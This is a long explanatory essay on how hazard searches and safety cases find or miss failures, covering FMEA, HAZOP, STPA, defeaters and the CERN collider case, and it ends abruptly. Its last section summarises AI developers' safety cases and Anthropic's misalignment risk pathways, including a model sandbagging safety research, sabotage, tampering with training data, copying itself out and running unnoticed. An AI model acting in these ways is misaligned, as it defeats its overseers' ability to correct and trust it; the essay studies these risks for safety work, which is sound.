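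Some of this disagreement may come from how the researchers counted. The SWIFT team did list "incorrect insertion of dose and duration" in the patient's record, and a more generous judge might have matched that with recording the wrong dose. When two of the researchers first compared the lists independently, their agreement on what matched was only moderate (a kappa of 0.48, where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect agreement). If they were too strict, there are fewer than 190 risks. But there may be more, because obvious risks are easy for both teams to find, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low.

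The study can't show which method is better. The SWIFT team had two hours, and the FMEA team had six, including lunch. Nine of the ten participants still wanted more time. Only one team used each method, so any difference in results could also be due to who was on each team.

### Risks outside the diagram

The warfarin service's other records, including incident investigations, staff interviews and governance board minutes, pointed to communication with other services, especially family doctors, as a major weakness. According to Potts and colleagues, the most serious risks seemed to arise when patients moved between organisations. Both teams largely missed these risks because the task diagram covered only what the service controlled.

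Neither team mentioned needle safety, even though the clinic takes blood. Neither mentioned that the electronic record might disagree with the paper record each patient carries. The FMEA team raised the general problem of how well patients understand their treatment, but "parked" it because it didn't fit the procedure, and never put it on the final list.

A third team with the same diagram might have found more of the 190 risks and still missed the ones between organisations. Capture-recapture can't properly estimate how many of those there are, because it assumes both teams had some chance of finding every risk. Potts and colleagues recommend recording any issue that seems out of scope and returning to it regularly, in case the scope was wrong.

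### Comparing the lists with real incidents

Reported incidents can be used to check an FMEA without a second team. For the antibiotics, the researchers searched the trust's database for the three years up to January 2009 and found 22 incidents within the scope of the FMEAs. The teams had listed the type of failure involved in 13 of them. Of the nine they had missed, seven were doses that the patient never received and two were prescriptions that specified the wrong way to give the drug.

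Staff reported missed doses more often than any other failure. HAZOP's guide word "no" would at least have led someone to ask what happens if the dose never arrives. Reports of missed doses were already in the hospitals' own database when the teams met.

The researchers also asked 56 other health professionals to review the results, but only three replied, all consultants. One pointed out that the teams had left out checking for allergies and recording the patient's age and weight. On the hospital ward with the AI dosing assistant, a team that left out recording the patient's weight would never find the mix-up between pounds and kilograms.

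The teams' scores also matched the incident reports poorly. Their estimates of how likely a failure was had little to do with how often staff had reported it. They scored the severity of most failures at 5 to 7 out of 10, while staff who reported similar incidents described the harm as minor or nil. That may be because the staff had seen what happened to the patient, and the teams were imagining the worst.

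At a British radiotherapy centre, a local FMEA of lung cancer treatment failed to anticipate 13 of 38 incidents. *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment* calls this comparable to an earlier team's experience.

However, incident reports are a poor sample of what goes wrong. *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* cites a comparison in which a reporting system picked up only about 6% of the harmful events that researchers found by reading patients' notes. The FMEA teams might have done better or worse on the other 94%. People are probably more likely to report a missed dose, which leaves a blank on a chart, than a slightly wrong dose, which is easier to overlook.

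A department can also use the reports to keep correcting its list of failure modes. *Improving the safety of radiotherapy treatment processes via incident‐driven FMEA feedback loops* describes a scheme in which a safety officer trained in FMEA checks whether each report of a new problem really is new. If the failure mode is already in the database, the officer links the report to it. A department that does this for a few years will have a record of how much its FMEA missed.

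### Chemical plants

In the Finnish study *On the reliability and validity of safety analysis* (1985), Suokas had analysts study the same object independently, then compared their results with each other, with those of other methods and with actual accidents. HAZOP and a second method, work safety analysis, produced plenty of useful information but had "obvious deficiencies" in identifying what contributes to accidents. Suokas attributes many of the omissions to the search procedures, which are more like rules of thumb than fixed instructions. That is a problem for HAZOP's stopping rule, because even if a team uses every guide word on every pipe, as the rule requires, different people will think of different things when they hear "less flow".

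Suokas and Pyy (1988), in *Evaluation of the validity of four hazard identification methods with event descriptions*, started instead from descriptions of accidents and disturbances. They collected 51 from seven Finnish process plants and added 18 from a data bank. For each contributing cause, they judged whether an analyst would have found it by applying any of four methods to the whole plant. The methods were HAZOP, FMEA, action error analysis (which looks at operators' mistakes) and the management oversight and risk tree (which covers how an organisation is run).

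The methods would have found an estimated 55% of the causes. They would have found 66% of the physical causes, 49% of the human ones and 33% of those to do with management and information. Maintenance errors, design errors and operators' misreadings of the state of the plant were the hardest to find. The Nimrod's safety case went wrong largely because of management failures, and these methods did worst on causes of that kind.

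Suokas and Pyy already knew what had caused each accident when they judged whether a method would have found the cause, and nobody ran a new HAZOP or FMEA for the study. Causes usually seem easier to find in hindsight, so 55% could be too high. The figure also covers all four methods, not just HAZOP.

The Process Improvement Institute, a consultancy, reports much better results. It had two equivalent teams of experts do separate HAZOPs of the same unit, and repeated this at several sites. The teams' findings overlapped by 80%, and each team missed only 5% of the major accident scenarios that the other had found.

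The difference may plausibly arise because these were expert teams, while the warfarin team were beginners, and because the diagrams of a chemical plant show more of what matters than a flowchart of a clinic does. The consultancy also has a commercial interest in HAZOP looking reliable. Even close agreement doesn't show that the teams' lists are complete, because teams that learned the method in the same way may have the same gaps.

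| Source | What the researchers compared | Missed |
|---|---|---:|
| *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* | FMEAs of two antibiotics with 22 reported incidents | 41% |
| *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment* | An FMEA of lung radiotherapy with 38 incidents | 34% |
| Suokas and Pyy | Four methods, judged afterwards, with the causes of 69 incidents | 45% |
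| Process Improvement Institute | One HAZOP team's major scenarios with the other team's | 5% |

The US Chemical Safety Board, which investigates industrial accidents, has documented hazards that real studies overlooked. At BP's Texas City refinery, where an explosion during a start-up killed 15 people in 2005, the hazard studies hadn't considered start-up and shutdown. The studies also relied on alarms that turned out not to work. At Chevron's Richmond refinery, the analysts hadn't identified the type of corrosion that led to a major fire. HAZOP has guide words for start-up, so better use of the method might have caught the omission at Texas City, but it would not have revealed a kind of corrosion the analysts didn't think of.

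### Does STPA find more?

In *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques for Safety-Critical Software*, Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015) had 21 students apply fault trees, FMEA and STPA to three systems: train doors, anti-lock brakes and aircraft collision avoidance. With STPA, the students identified a wider range of software safety requirements but needed more time. They found the three methods about equally easy to understand and use.

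This is one of the few controlled comparisons, and it favours STPA. But a safety requirement isn't the same as an overlooked accident, and students may use a method very differently from engineers with ten years' experience of it. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner's group in Stuttgart also developed software for STPA, so they had some stake in the result.

In *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*, Sulaman and colleagues (2019) used both methods on a system that helps a car avoid hitting what is in front of it, and got similar results. Their STPA came from an earlier study of the same system, so what the researchers learned then may have carried over to the FMEA.

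It is also hard to say what finding "more" hazards means, because the methods count different things. *Systematic review of prospective hazard analysis in radiation therapy* (Hindmarsh, Dieterich and colleagues, 2025) includes a 2016 American study that applied both FMEA and STPA to radiosurgery, a very precise form of radiotherapy. The FMEA produced 132 failure modes. The STPA produced 83 unsafe commands and 472 scenarios explaining how they might come about. So STPA found either fewer problems than FMEA or more than three times as many, depending on whether you count commands or scenarios. There are nearly six scenarios for each unsafe command, and an FMEA team might well put several of these in one row as alternative causes of the same failure.

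Even counts from a single method can be hard to compare. Hindmarsh and colleagues reviewed 62 studies and wanted to compare their results, but found too little overlap. In the FMEAs of a patient's ordinary route through radiotherapy, the number of failure modes ranged from 11 to 216, partly because some teams looked at less of the process.

They do say that FMEA and STPA focus on different aspects of risk and can identify different causes. Leveson, who invented STPA, goes further in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*. She points out that most safety engineering tools are 50 to 70 years old, and argues that HAZOP and fault trees depend on assumptions about the causes of accidents that are no longer complete. Her argument is a good reason to expect STPA to find some hazards the older methods miss, especially in software, but we can't infer from it how many STPA finds, or how many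 an FMEA would catch that STPA misses.

In a pilot of STPA on Google's own systems, described by Falzone and Thomas in 2021, two engineers working part time for five months found defects tied to at least four major incidents. That is a lot for so little work, and it connects the analysis to real failures, which a count of scenarios does not. But Thomas co-wrote the *STPA Handbook*, and the pilot had no comparison group using FMEA or just reading the design carefully for five months. If the engineers already knew about an incident, that may also have made its cause easier to find.

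### When the hazard is already on the list

An accident can show that a search missed a hazard, but only if someone can check which hazards were listed beforehand. The space shuttle is a good example because so many of NASA's records are public.

Before *Challenger* broke apart in 1986, NASA's managers put the risk of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight. Working engineers told Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the accident, that it was closer to 1 in 100. In *Shuttle Risk Progression*, Hamlin and colleagues (2011) used 30 years of flights and a detailed risk model to estimate that the earliest flights had roughly a 1 in 10 chance of ending in disaster. The risk hardly fell over the first 25 flights because NASA hadn't dealt with the main causes.

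NASA's search for failures had found the cause of the *Challenger* accident. NASA had done an FMEA, and by the end of 1982 its list of critical items included the booster rocket joint that later leaked, because the joint's failure could destroy the shuttle. Officials then waived the rule that required a working backup for such a part. As with the Nimrod's hot-air duct, people had correctly identified the hazard and decided to accept it.

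The crash of a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco in October 2023 is harder to use as evidence. Another car hit a pedestrian and threw her into the robotaxi's path. The robotaxi struck her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. An analyst using STPA would have had to ask when pulling over after a collision could do harm, and might have thought of someone under the car. We would need Cruise's list of hazards from before the crash to know whether its engineers had missed this one. They could have missed it, or listed it and decided it was too rare to matter, and the robotaxi would have behaved the same way in either case.

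Even when teams act on what they find, they often choose the easy remedy. Teams recommended new or changed procedures in 62% of the radiotherapy studies that Hindmarsh and colleagues reviewed, more checks in 54% and more training in 44%. Very few teams proposed redesigning the process so that the failure couldn't happen. Most of the recommendations gave staff more to do, though the guidance that introduced FMEA to the field was meant to make existing checks more efficient.

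### Do safety cases work?

The evidence for failure searches is patchy, and the evidence for safety cases is worse. Habli and colleagues call it poor, and they found very little research on whether the money and effort spent on a safety case would do more good elsewhere. Some reports describe big projects that used safety cases and went well, such as the Channel Tunnel, but Habli and colleagues regard these reports as little more than detailed anecdotes.

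A 2017 NASA review by Rinehart and colleagues collected seven claims about the benefits of safety cases. One is that they are more comprehensive than conventional methods alone, which would mean engineers overlook less. Another is that they organise information better. Habli and colleagues consider such claims too broad to test as they stand. Graydon, a NASA researcher, has tried to break them down into hypotheses of the form "this kind of argument gives this person more of this benefit than that alternative". Habli and colleagues think these hypotheses still need to specify the type of system and the circumstances in which people build it, since a safety case may help with one system and waste time on another.

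They also want researchers to explain how a safety case is supposed to make a system safer. For instance, someone writing the safety case might notice a contradiction, tell the designers and get them to change the system. Researchers could watch for each of these steps, and might find that the outcome depends on whether the designers respect the writer.

NASA has also reviewed techniques for calculating how far a reader should trust a safety argument. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Holloway, 2016) examined twelve of them. Most of the inventors had only applied their technique to an example and got a plausible answer. Only two of the techniques had been assessed empirically. For nine, Graydon and Holloway found cases in which the technique gave an implausible answer, often by making small changes to the inventors' own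 examples. They were testing the arithmetic, so their results don't show that the safety arguments are bad. But the results do suggest that reviewers have very little reason to rely on these numbers when approving a system.

There appears to be no published experiment in which one group wrote an argument that a system was safe, another searched the same system for failures, and someone counted what each had missed. The change of question at QNX comes close, but it had no comparison group.

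Habli and colleagues have sketched a study that would come closer. Aircraft software developers would use one or more of three approaches: a safety case drawn in GSN, a detailed log of hazards showing that every risk is low or tolerable, or the free-text documents that an existing aviation software standard requires. Researchers would use surveys, interviews and observation to find out how well the engineers understood how software could contribute to a hazard. They would then count safety events caused by the software over five years of operation.

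Habli and colleagues suggest that such a study might test, for example, whether a clearer argument would make very little difference for a conventional braking system but reduce accidents for software that steers an aircraft along the ground without a pilot. The contrast seems plausible, because engineers already know most of the ways brakes can fail. Habli and colleagues admit that the study would be expensive and that companies are unlikely to pay for the same safety work twice. They think observing real projects is more practical, even though experiments would be better.

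### The missing trial

A smaller trial could leave out the five years of flying and count overlooked hazards directly. The hospital studies suggest how to avoid some of the problems.

Researchers would start with a real system that has been used long enough to have a good record of incidents, and describe it as it was before any of them happened. The description would have to include the organisations and people around the system, or every team would miss the same things, as the warfarin teams did. None of the participants should know the system's history.

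They would then assign teams at random to one of three tasks, with the same number of hours for each:

- Write an argument that the system is safe.
- Search for failures, using HAZOP or STPA.
- Spend half the time searching for failures and the other half writing an argument based on the results.

The third task matters because a good safety case is supposed to include a search. Comparing these teams with those that only searched would show whether writing the argument led teams to find fewer hazards. If it did, it would be worth knowing how much the argument helped the people who had to approve the system.

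Before the judges scored the findings, someone would have to rewrite each one as a plain sentence, because the format of an argument or a HAZOP table would show which task the team had done. The judges would also need to agree in advance on what counts as the same hazard, given how often the warfarin researchers disagreed. In a second stage, new people would each read one of the finished documents and try to name what was missing from it.

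The trial would need a lot of teams. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are 20 known hazards and that a team writing an argument notices 8 of them on average, with a standard deviation of 3 between teams. Suppose also that searching for failures raises the average by 30%, to 10.4. For an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% level of significance, the standard formula for the number of teams per task is:

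n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 3² ÷ 2.4² ≈ 25

With three tasks and five people in each team, that comes to 375 people. Potts and colleagues had ten.

A cheaper trial could use students, as Abdulkhaleq and Wagner did, but students don't know how people on a night shift work. A one-day trial would also leave out the later rounds of a real analysis. In *Risk analysis of a distillation unit* (1982), Taylor, Hansen and colleagues carried out their analysis at several stages while engineers were designing and building a chemical plant. A team that overlooks a hazard in the first round may find it in the second, when the team can examine the pipes.

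## Can a safety case include a systematic search for its own flaws?

A team can make the search for failures part of the safety case by writing down reasons to doubt each step of the argument and then trying to remove them. Engineers have done this for real systems, including the Large Hadron Collider, and found problems that earlier documents didn't cover. Nobody seems to have tested whether they would have found more with FMEA or HAZOP in the same time. The team may also remove every doubt on its list and still have missed an important one.

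### Building an argument out of doubts

A defeater is a specific reason to doubt a claim, piece of evidence or reasoning step in a safety case. Eliminative argumentation involves listing the defeaters for each part of the argument and looking for evidence that removes them. *Eliminative Induction* (Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein, 2013) proposed this as a way to judge how much confidence a safety case deserves. *Confidence About Evidence and Its Role in an Argument* (Goodenough, 2015) defines confidence as "absence of doubt". On this view, a tenth successful test adds confidence only if it removes a doubt that the first nine did not.

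There are three kinds of defeater, and the hospital ward's safety argument is open to all of them:

| Kind | What it casts doubt on | Example on the ward |
|---|---|---|
| Rebutting | A claim | The safety case claims that a pharmacist checks each order, but the computer's log shows 30 approvals in one minute at 3 a.m. |
| Undermining | An item of evidence | The drafts "nearly always matched" the doctors' doses, but whoever compared them counted blank drafts as matches. |
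| Undercutting | The step from the evidence or sub-claims to the conclusion | The software blocks every dose above the limit, but a dose below the limit can also be harmful. |

Undercutting defeaters are the easiest to miss, because all the claims and evidence can still be true.

Even a mathematical proof can have defeaters, and the Software Engineering Institute's *Perfect Argument* (2015) treats proofs in safety cases this way. If someone proved that a version of the ward's software blocks every dose above the limit, a reader could still doubt that the hospital had installed that version.

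Authors who can't remove a doubt leave it in the safety case as a "residual" doubt, where the person deciding whether to use the system can see it.

BlackBerry QNX used eliminative argumentation for the 2018 safety case that turned up more than twenty missed problems. Hobbs describes one involving a document that QNX regularly sends its customers, listing bugs that could affect safety. Anyone who asked whether the document went out regularly would have been told yes. The engineers instead wrote down their doubts that it might be incomplete, inaccurate or late. They couldn't rule out the last doubt, and found that the company sometimes sent the document late. The new method also saved work, because QNX no longer had to write separate versions of the argument for its auditors and its own engineers.

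### Counting the doubts

Some researchers turn a list of defeaters into a score called "Baconian probability", the share of the identified doubts that the authors have removed, such as 3 out of 4. Graydon points out in *Uncertainty and Confidence in Safety Logic* that this figure means little unless we know what the four doubts were, or how thoroughly suitable people had looked for others.

The score can also move in the wrong direction, so a manager who wants a high score would prefer that the team raise trivial doubts than find serious problems. Suppose the ward's team has removed 3 of its 4 doubts, or 75%. If it adds ten trivial doubts and removes them all, the score rises to 13 out of 14, or 93%. If it instead finds one serious problem that it can't yet fix, the score falls to 3 out of 5, or 60%.

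Graydon and Holloway found that more complicated calculations can mislead too. Graydon suggests a test for one such method, the Bayesian belief network. Researchers would give safety experts the same evidence, have half judge it with a network and half with a simpler method, and see which half agreed more among themselves. Experts who disagree can't all be right, though experts who agree could still all be wrong.

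Researchers could test defeaters similarly by having two teams list doubts about the same safety case and comparing the lists. There is no obvious reason to expect the lists to match much better than the hospital teams' FMEAs did.

### Assurance 2.0

Robin Bloomfield of City St George's, University of London, and John Rushby of the research institute SRI International developed a stricter kind of safety case called Assurance 2.0. They first set it out in 2020 and summarise it in an appendix to *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2024). The writers of a case still argue that the system is safe, but they have to make each step of the argument as tight as possible and then attack it.

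A step is tight if its sub-claims guarantee the claim above them. This usually requires an extra statement, called a side-claim. On the ward, "the software blocks every dose above the limit" doesn't guarantee that "the software blocks every harmful dose". The step needs the side-claim "every harmful dose is above the limit", which any pharmacist could see is false. If the authors can't make a step tight, they flag it as inductive and take special care over it.

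Authors also have to separate what the evidence is from what they think it means. The ward's log may show that a pharmacist opened and approved every order, but the safety case needs the pharmacist to catch wrong doses. To judge how well evidence supports a claim, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest measures such as this one:

log [ P(E, if C is true) ÷ P(E, if C is false) ]

C is the claim and E is the evidence. If the evidence is equally likely whether the claim is true or false, the ratio is 1, its logarithm is 0, and the evidence doesn't support the claim.

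Suppose the claim is that the pharmacist catches 19 out of 20 wrong drafts, and the worry is that the pharmacist catches only half. The log would contain the same approvals either way, so it scores 0. Now suppose the hospital plants 20 wrong drafts, with someone ready to stop them before they reach a patient, and the pharmacist catches 19. The chance of that result is about 38% if the claim is true and about 0.002% if the pharmacist catches half. The ratio is about 20,000, and the score is its base-10 logarithm, 4.3. But the planted errors would have to be as hard to spot as real ones, because a pharmacist might catch 19 glaring overdoses and still miss a child's dose based on the wrong weight.

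The authors and their critics then look for defeaters. Each defeater gets a small argument for or against it. By the end, the authors must have refuted each one or accepted it as a residual risk, and they must eliminate any residual risk that isn't negligible. They can leave refuted defeaters in the safety case as commentary.

Bloomfield and Rushby want the finished case to be "indefeasible", meaning that no credible new information would change the verdict. This is a good aim, but a team can't be certain it has succeeded, because it can run out of doubts to raise without having considered every important one.

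Fixing one problem can also create another. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of engineers who add a fire suppression system to an aircraft's electronics bay and then have to consider what happens if that system fails. On the ward, a lower dose limit would catch many underdoses, but it might also block the very small dose that a patient with failing kidneys needs. So the search for defeaters has to start again after each change.

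According to Bloomfield and Rushby, accidents to modern aircraft have come from safety requirements that didn't deal with all the hazards, and none came from a failure to check that a system met its requirements. Before the fatal Boeing 737 crashes involving the MCAS flight-control software, for example, nobody had dealt with the likelihood and dangers of a fault in a single sensor. If other industries are similar, a team searching its safety case for flaws should shift some of its effort from questioning its test results to questioning whether it tested for the right things.

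### Counter-cases and the dispute over "risk cases"

A defeater is a doubt about one point. A counter-case is a structured argument that the system is not safe enough, or that the safety case does not show that it is. One for the ward might run:

1. The dose limit doesn't block low doses, so the pharmacist is the only check on them.
2. At night, one pharmacist covers three wards and approves orders in batches.
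3. Doctors often start antibiotics for serious infections at night.
4. A patient with a serious infection can therefore get far too little antibiotic, with no working check.

A list of separate defeaters could miss this. Someone might answer the doubt about low doses by saying that the pharmacist will catch them, and the doubt about tired pharmacists by saying that the software will block a dangerous dose. Each answer sounds reasonable, but neither safeguard protects this patient. An author who has to build a whole argument against the system is more likely to consider the two doubts together.

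Bloomfield and Rushby recommend counter-cases to guard against confirmation bias. They also find alternative cases useful when people agree on the facts but have different values. A hospital manager and a patients' group might accept the same estimate of harmful orders but disagree about whether it is low enough.

In AI safety, people sometimes call a counter-case a "risk case", and the term has caused a dispute. In a 2024 paper on safety cases for advanced AI, Clymer and colleagues suggest that reviewers look at a risk case alongside the developer's safety case. The *International AI Safety Report* later cited this recommendation. Feakins and colleagues object that authorities such as Britain's Ministry of Defence have already reviewed risk cases and rejected them. They add that risk cases were originally meant to replace safety cases, not accompany them.

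The two proposals seem to concern different documents. Haddon-Cave's "risk case" was still a safety case, renamed to remind its authors to concentrate on managing risks. Clymer and colleagues want a second document arguing against the safety case. The ministry's rejection of Haddon-Cave's proposal is therefore weak evidence against theirs, especially because Feakins and colleagues don't give the ministry's reasons.

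Feakins and colleagues are more convincing when they say that Clymer and colleagues cover the idea only briefly. A counter-case needs an author who knows the system well and won't suffer for writing a convincing one, and it isn't obvious who that would be. No experiment seems to have compared reviewers who read both documents with reviewers who read only the safety case.

### A trial on the Large Hadron Collider

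The best-documented trial of eliminative argumentation involves the Large Hadron Collider, CERN's particle accelerator. Two beams of particles travel in opposite directions around a ring at nearly the speed of light. Each beam has as much energy as an aircraft carrier moving at 12 knots, so a stray beam can badly damage the machine. About 4,000 monitors detect stray particles. If something goes wrong, the protection system has 400 millionths of a second to steer the beams out of the ring into a large graphite block.

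*Assurance Case Arguments in the Large* (Millet, Diemert and colleagues, 2023) describes a safety case for this system. Four people wrote it from public documents in about three months. It took about 92 working days, including time spent learning how the system works. The case contains just over 500 boxes, 105 of which are defeaters.

One of the claims was that the system would pass on an order to dump the beams in less than 100 millionths of a second. The team listed four ways this could fail, including damage to the line that carries the signal. They then removed this doubt with evidence that the line carries a constant signal while all is well. Damage stops the signal, and the system treats its absence as an order to dump the beams.

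Three senior CERN experts reviewed the finished safety case. Viger, Joyce and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Usefulness of Assurance Cases*, report how the 105 defeaters stood after that review:

| What the team and CERN concluded | Defeaters |
|---|---:|
| The documents explained the problem and its remedy precisely | 23 |
| The documents covered the problem, but the remedy wasn't simple or obvious | 57 |
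| The documents dealt with the problem without spelling it out | 14 |
| The documents didn't explore the problem | 3 |
| The risk remained | 7 |
| The doubt wasn't relevant | 1 |

The ten defeaters in the "didn't explore" and "risk remained" rows are the main result. Millet and colleagues say these expose unmitigated risks, which CERN's experts confirmed. Viger and colleagues say only that the ten were relevant and that the public documents they had used didn't cover them in detail. CERN's engineers may have known about some of the ten for years, so we can't tell how many they had overlooked.

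Viger and colleagues also calculate how complete the list was. The team had correctly marked 102 defeaters as relevant. CERN's experts found six more that the team had missed or misjudged: two it had dismissed as irrelevant, three it had written as claims instead of doubts, and one that was entirely new. That gives the team a recall, or share of the relevant defeaters that it found, of:

102 ÷ (102 + 6) = 94%

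This is much better than the FMEA teams did in hospitals, but the comparison isn't fair because the CERN experts read the team's list and added to it, whereas the hospital teams made their lists separately. Like the mechanics with the shortened fault tree, the experts may have overestimated how complete the list was. If they had written their own list first, they might well have found more than one new doubt. The system had also been running for years, and its documents already described many of the dangers. Viger and colleagues expect lower figures for newer systems.

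The safety case was better at finding problems that crossed from one part of the system to another, which a HAZOP can easily miss. Each of the four authors wrote about a different part. One claim was that the components that absorb a stray beam could take the heat, but this is true only if the beam has its normal density, which a different part of the system monitors. The authors found six such links between their sections, all while dealing with defeaters.

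The authors also tracked how quickly they added new defeaters, and used this to judge when they understood the system well enough to ask CERN probing questions. That seems a better use for a count of defeaters than calculating a confidence score.

About 92 days of work is very little for a protection system that cost around $200 million. But several of the authors work for Critical Systems Labs, a Canadian company that writes safety cases and makes the software they used, so they had an interest in a good result. The authors didn't compare their method with any other, but they say a safety case shouldn't replace fault trees or FMEA.

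### Looking for objections before the design is finished

CERN had built the collider long before the team wrote its safety case. Hawkins wants engineers to look for objections much earlier, while changing the design is still cheap. Each time the authors add a level to the argument, they must list the significant challenges to it, decide how to deal with each one, and make the necessary changes before going on to the next level.

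In the insulin pump example, Hawkins shows five ways to respond to a challenge:

- The authors can show that it is wrong. A user might modify the pump, but tests show that the pump is tamper-proof.
- They can change the system or the argument, as they did when they added allergic reactions to the list of hazards.
- They can give reasons for confidence. The design document might not match the pumps that leave the factory, so the authors describe who wrote it, who reviewed it and how the company keeps it up to date.
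- They can point to what will happen in use. People might not follow the user's guide, so the operator trains them and audits what they do. Some of this evidence won't exist until hospitals start using the pump.
- They can arrange to watch for trouble, for instance by having users report any new hazard.

Hawkins keeps the reasons for confidence in a separate argument from the one about hazards. Mixing the two often makes the argument so long and rambling that readers lose track of why the system is supposed to be safe. The record of past challenges stays available, but readers can hide it to see only the main argument.

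On the ward, the team would have to stop after writing "if a draft is above the limit, the software blocks it" and ask what could be wrong with that. If someone thought of low doses, the supplier could add a lower limit before anyone wrote the software.

The method's weakness is that the people who write the safety case also judge the challenges to it. Showing that a challenge is wrong usually takes the least work of the five responses, so people under pressure will be tempted to choose it too often. The Nimrod team's decision that a fire was "improbable" was a response of this kind. Hawkins includes an independent review by people who had no part in writing the safety case and may know of problems with similar systems. But the evidence for the method so far is the pump example, and Hawkins leaves trials by independent developers on more complex systems to later work.

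### Ready-made lists of questions

People writing a safety case don't have to think of every doubt themselves. UL 4600, an American standard for self-driving vehicles first published in 2020, includes long lists of prompts about things that others have overlooked or got wrong. The writers must address some prompts for every vehicle, but can set others aside if they record a good reason. The prompts are much more specific than HAZOP's guide words, and the standard's maintainers can add to them as the industry learns from its mistakes.

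A list like this for hospital dosing software might include low doses, mixed-up patients and weights in the wrong units. Checking against it would have caught three of the four failures in the ward's first safety argument. It would help less with accidents of a kind that no hospital had seen before. A long official list may also discourage people from looking beyond it, so it is probably better for a team to write its own list first and then compare the two.

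### Defeaters from language models

Language models can now suggest defeaters in seconds. Asking one to argue that a system is safe is a serious risk, because it may invent a reason. *AI-Supported Eliminative Argumentation* (Viger, 2025) gives the example of an engineer who asks whether a car's automatic braking works at night. The model answers that it does, citing infrared sensors that the car doesn't have. If the engineer asks for defeaters instead, an invention like this wastes time but doesn't make anyone wrongly confident.

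Viger and colleagues had a model write 171 defeaters for two safety cases, the one for the collider and one for a car's adaptive cruise control. Three reviewers assessed them and found that about 52% gave concrete details of what the problem was, where it was in the argument and why it mattered. Only about 5% were beyond repair, for instance because they were incoherent or irrelevant to the system.

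The details matter because a model can easily produce useless doubts that apply to any system, such as "There might be an unconsidered factor somewhere." A useful defeater for the cruise control was that the safety case didn't consider whether the system could cope with incorrect sensor readings, so the tests might not cover enough.

Eight practitioners also tried the method while working on safety cases. They added about 32% of the model's suggestions and found the suggestions easy to review, especially as a check after their own first attempt. About 23% of the defeaters came only from the people and about 30% only from the model, so either alone would have missed many of them. But a doubt added to a safety case may not reveal a real danger, and Viger doesn't report how many of the model's suggestions led anyone to change a system.

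In *CoDefeater*, Gohar and Lutz (2024) also tried language models on two systems. The models found defeaters that people had already identified and plausible ones that nobody had foreseen. All these results are from May 2025 or earlier, and models have improved greatly since then, so they would probably do better now.

A model can produce hundreds of doubts, so the slow part is deciding which ones deserve attention. *Automating Quality Assessment with NLP of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (2026) measures how far the human reviewers agreed with each other, then describes software for rating the same 171 defeaters automatically. This could save a lot of reading. But software and tired engineers alike may mistake a new doubt for an irrelevant one, so someone should regularly check a sample of what the software rejects.

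## How do AI developers' safety cases deal with failures?

AI developers usually search for ways their system could cause a catastrophe, list them, and then spend most of the safety case arguing that none of them is likely. Readers see much less of the search than of the argument. For example, Anthropic's August 2026 report is 186 pages long, and about two of those pages discuss whether its main list is complete.

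Each item on such a list is a risk pathway, a sequence of events by which a system could cause serious harm. AI developers often call a set of these pathways a threat model.

### The first proposals, in 2024

In 2024, Clymer and colleagues proposed a six-step procedure for AI safety cases, which they modelled on FMEA:

1. Define the AI system and the setting in which people will use it.
2. Decide which outcomes would be unacceptable.
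3. Justify any assumptions about the setting, such as that outsiders can't steal the model.
4. Divide the whole into subsystems.
5. For each subsystem, ask how it could bring about one of those outcomes, and assess the risk.
6. Ask what could go wrong when several subsystems act together.

The last step deals with combinations of failures, which an ordinary FMEA handles badly. But Clymer and colleagues are better known for four kinds of argument that a developer can make once it knows the dangers. An inability argument holds that the system lacks the capabilities to cause the harm. A control argument relies on the safeguards around the system, a trustworthiness argument on the system's good behaviour, and a deference argument on the judgement of another AI system that people have reason to trust. All four are reasons to expect things to go right, rather than ways to search for failures.

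Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute then built a template for an inability argument about hacking. It leads from risk pathways to tests, and from tests to a claim. Here is how it might work for an invented pathway:

1. The developer lists the risk pathways. In one of them, a criminal with little technical skill uses the model to break into a hospital's network.
2. The developer chooses test tasks that stand in for the hard parts. This criminal would need help finding a way in, so one task is to find a security flaw in a practice network.
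3. The developer decides how to run the test. The model gets good tools and many attempts, because a criminal would keep trying.
4. The model fails. If the task was easier than the real attack, the model probably can't give the criminal the help they need.
5. After doing the same for every other pathway, the developer claims that the model's hacking ability doesn't pose an unacceptable risk.

A pathway is like a cut set in a fault tree, because every step in it has to happen for the pathway to lead to harm. Showing that the model can't help with one essential step is therefore enough to rule out the pathway, provided the criminal can't do that step alone. But the final claim covers every pathway, including any that nobody listed, so the argument can be no stronger than the search for pathways in its first step.

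Feakins and colleagues found that, further along, the template claims the system "poses no risk of novel Cyberattack" and puts evidence directly beneath that claim, with no argument for why the evidence is enough. A reader would want to know, for instance, why failing at known attacks shows that a model can't invent a new one.

Inability arguments also stop working when models start passing the tests. Axios (2026) reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* that by August 2026, OpenAI was slowing the release of its Astra model because it couldn't rule out critical hacking capabilities.

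### Anthropic's eight pathways

Anthropic's *Risk Report* of August 2026 covers three dangers: misaligned models, AI that automates AI research, and chemical and biological weapons. Misaligned models pursue aims their developers didn't intend. The misalignment chapter has the most formal argument. It mainly concerns Claude Mythos 5 and a slightly more capable model, Model 2, that Anthropic uses only internally.

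The LessWrong post *making sense of the misalignment risk model in the anthropic* summarises the chapter's eight risk pathways:

- The model quietly puts less than its full effort into safety research.
- It sabotages particular pieces of safety research.
- It hides weaknesses in code that a later misaligned model could use.
- It tampers with the training data of later models.
- It copies itself to outside computers and runs there.
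- It keeps running inside the company without anyone's knowledge.
- It undermines research at other AI developers.
- It undermines decisions in major governments.

The inclusion of weak code and tampered training data shows that the developers have thought about how things go wrong. These problems might do no harm until a later model is developed, so someone looking only for immediate damage could easily leave them out.

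### How the claims fit together

Anthropic divides the possible harm into three parts: harm through the eight pathways, harm through some other pathway, and harm from misalignment that a person or an AI model created on purpose. For the eight pathways, it then separates three kinds of misalignment. "Pervasive" misalignment shows up across a wide range of situations, and "context-dependent" misalignment only in particular ones. The risk from each kind is roughly:

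chance that it exists × harm it would cause if nothing stopped it × chance that the safeguards fail

As the LessWrong post reconstructs it, Anthropic's ratings are:

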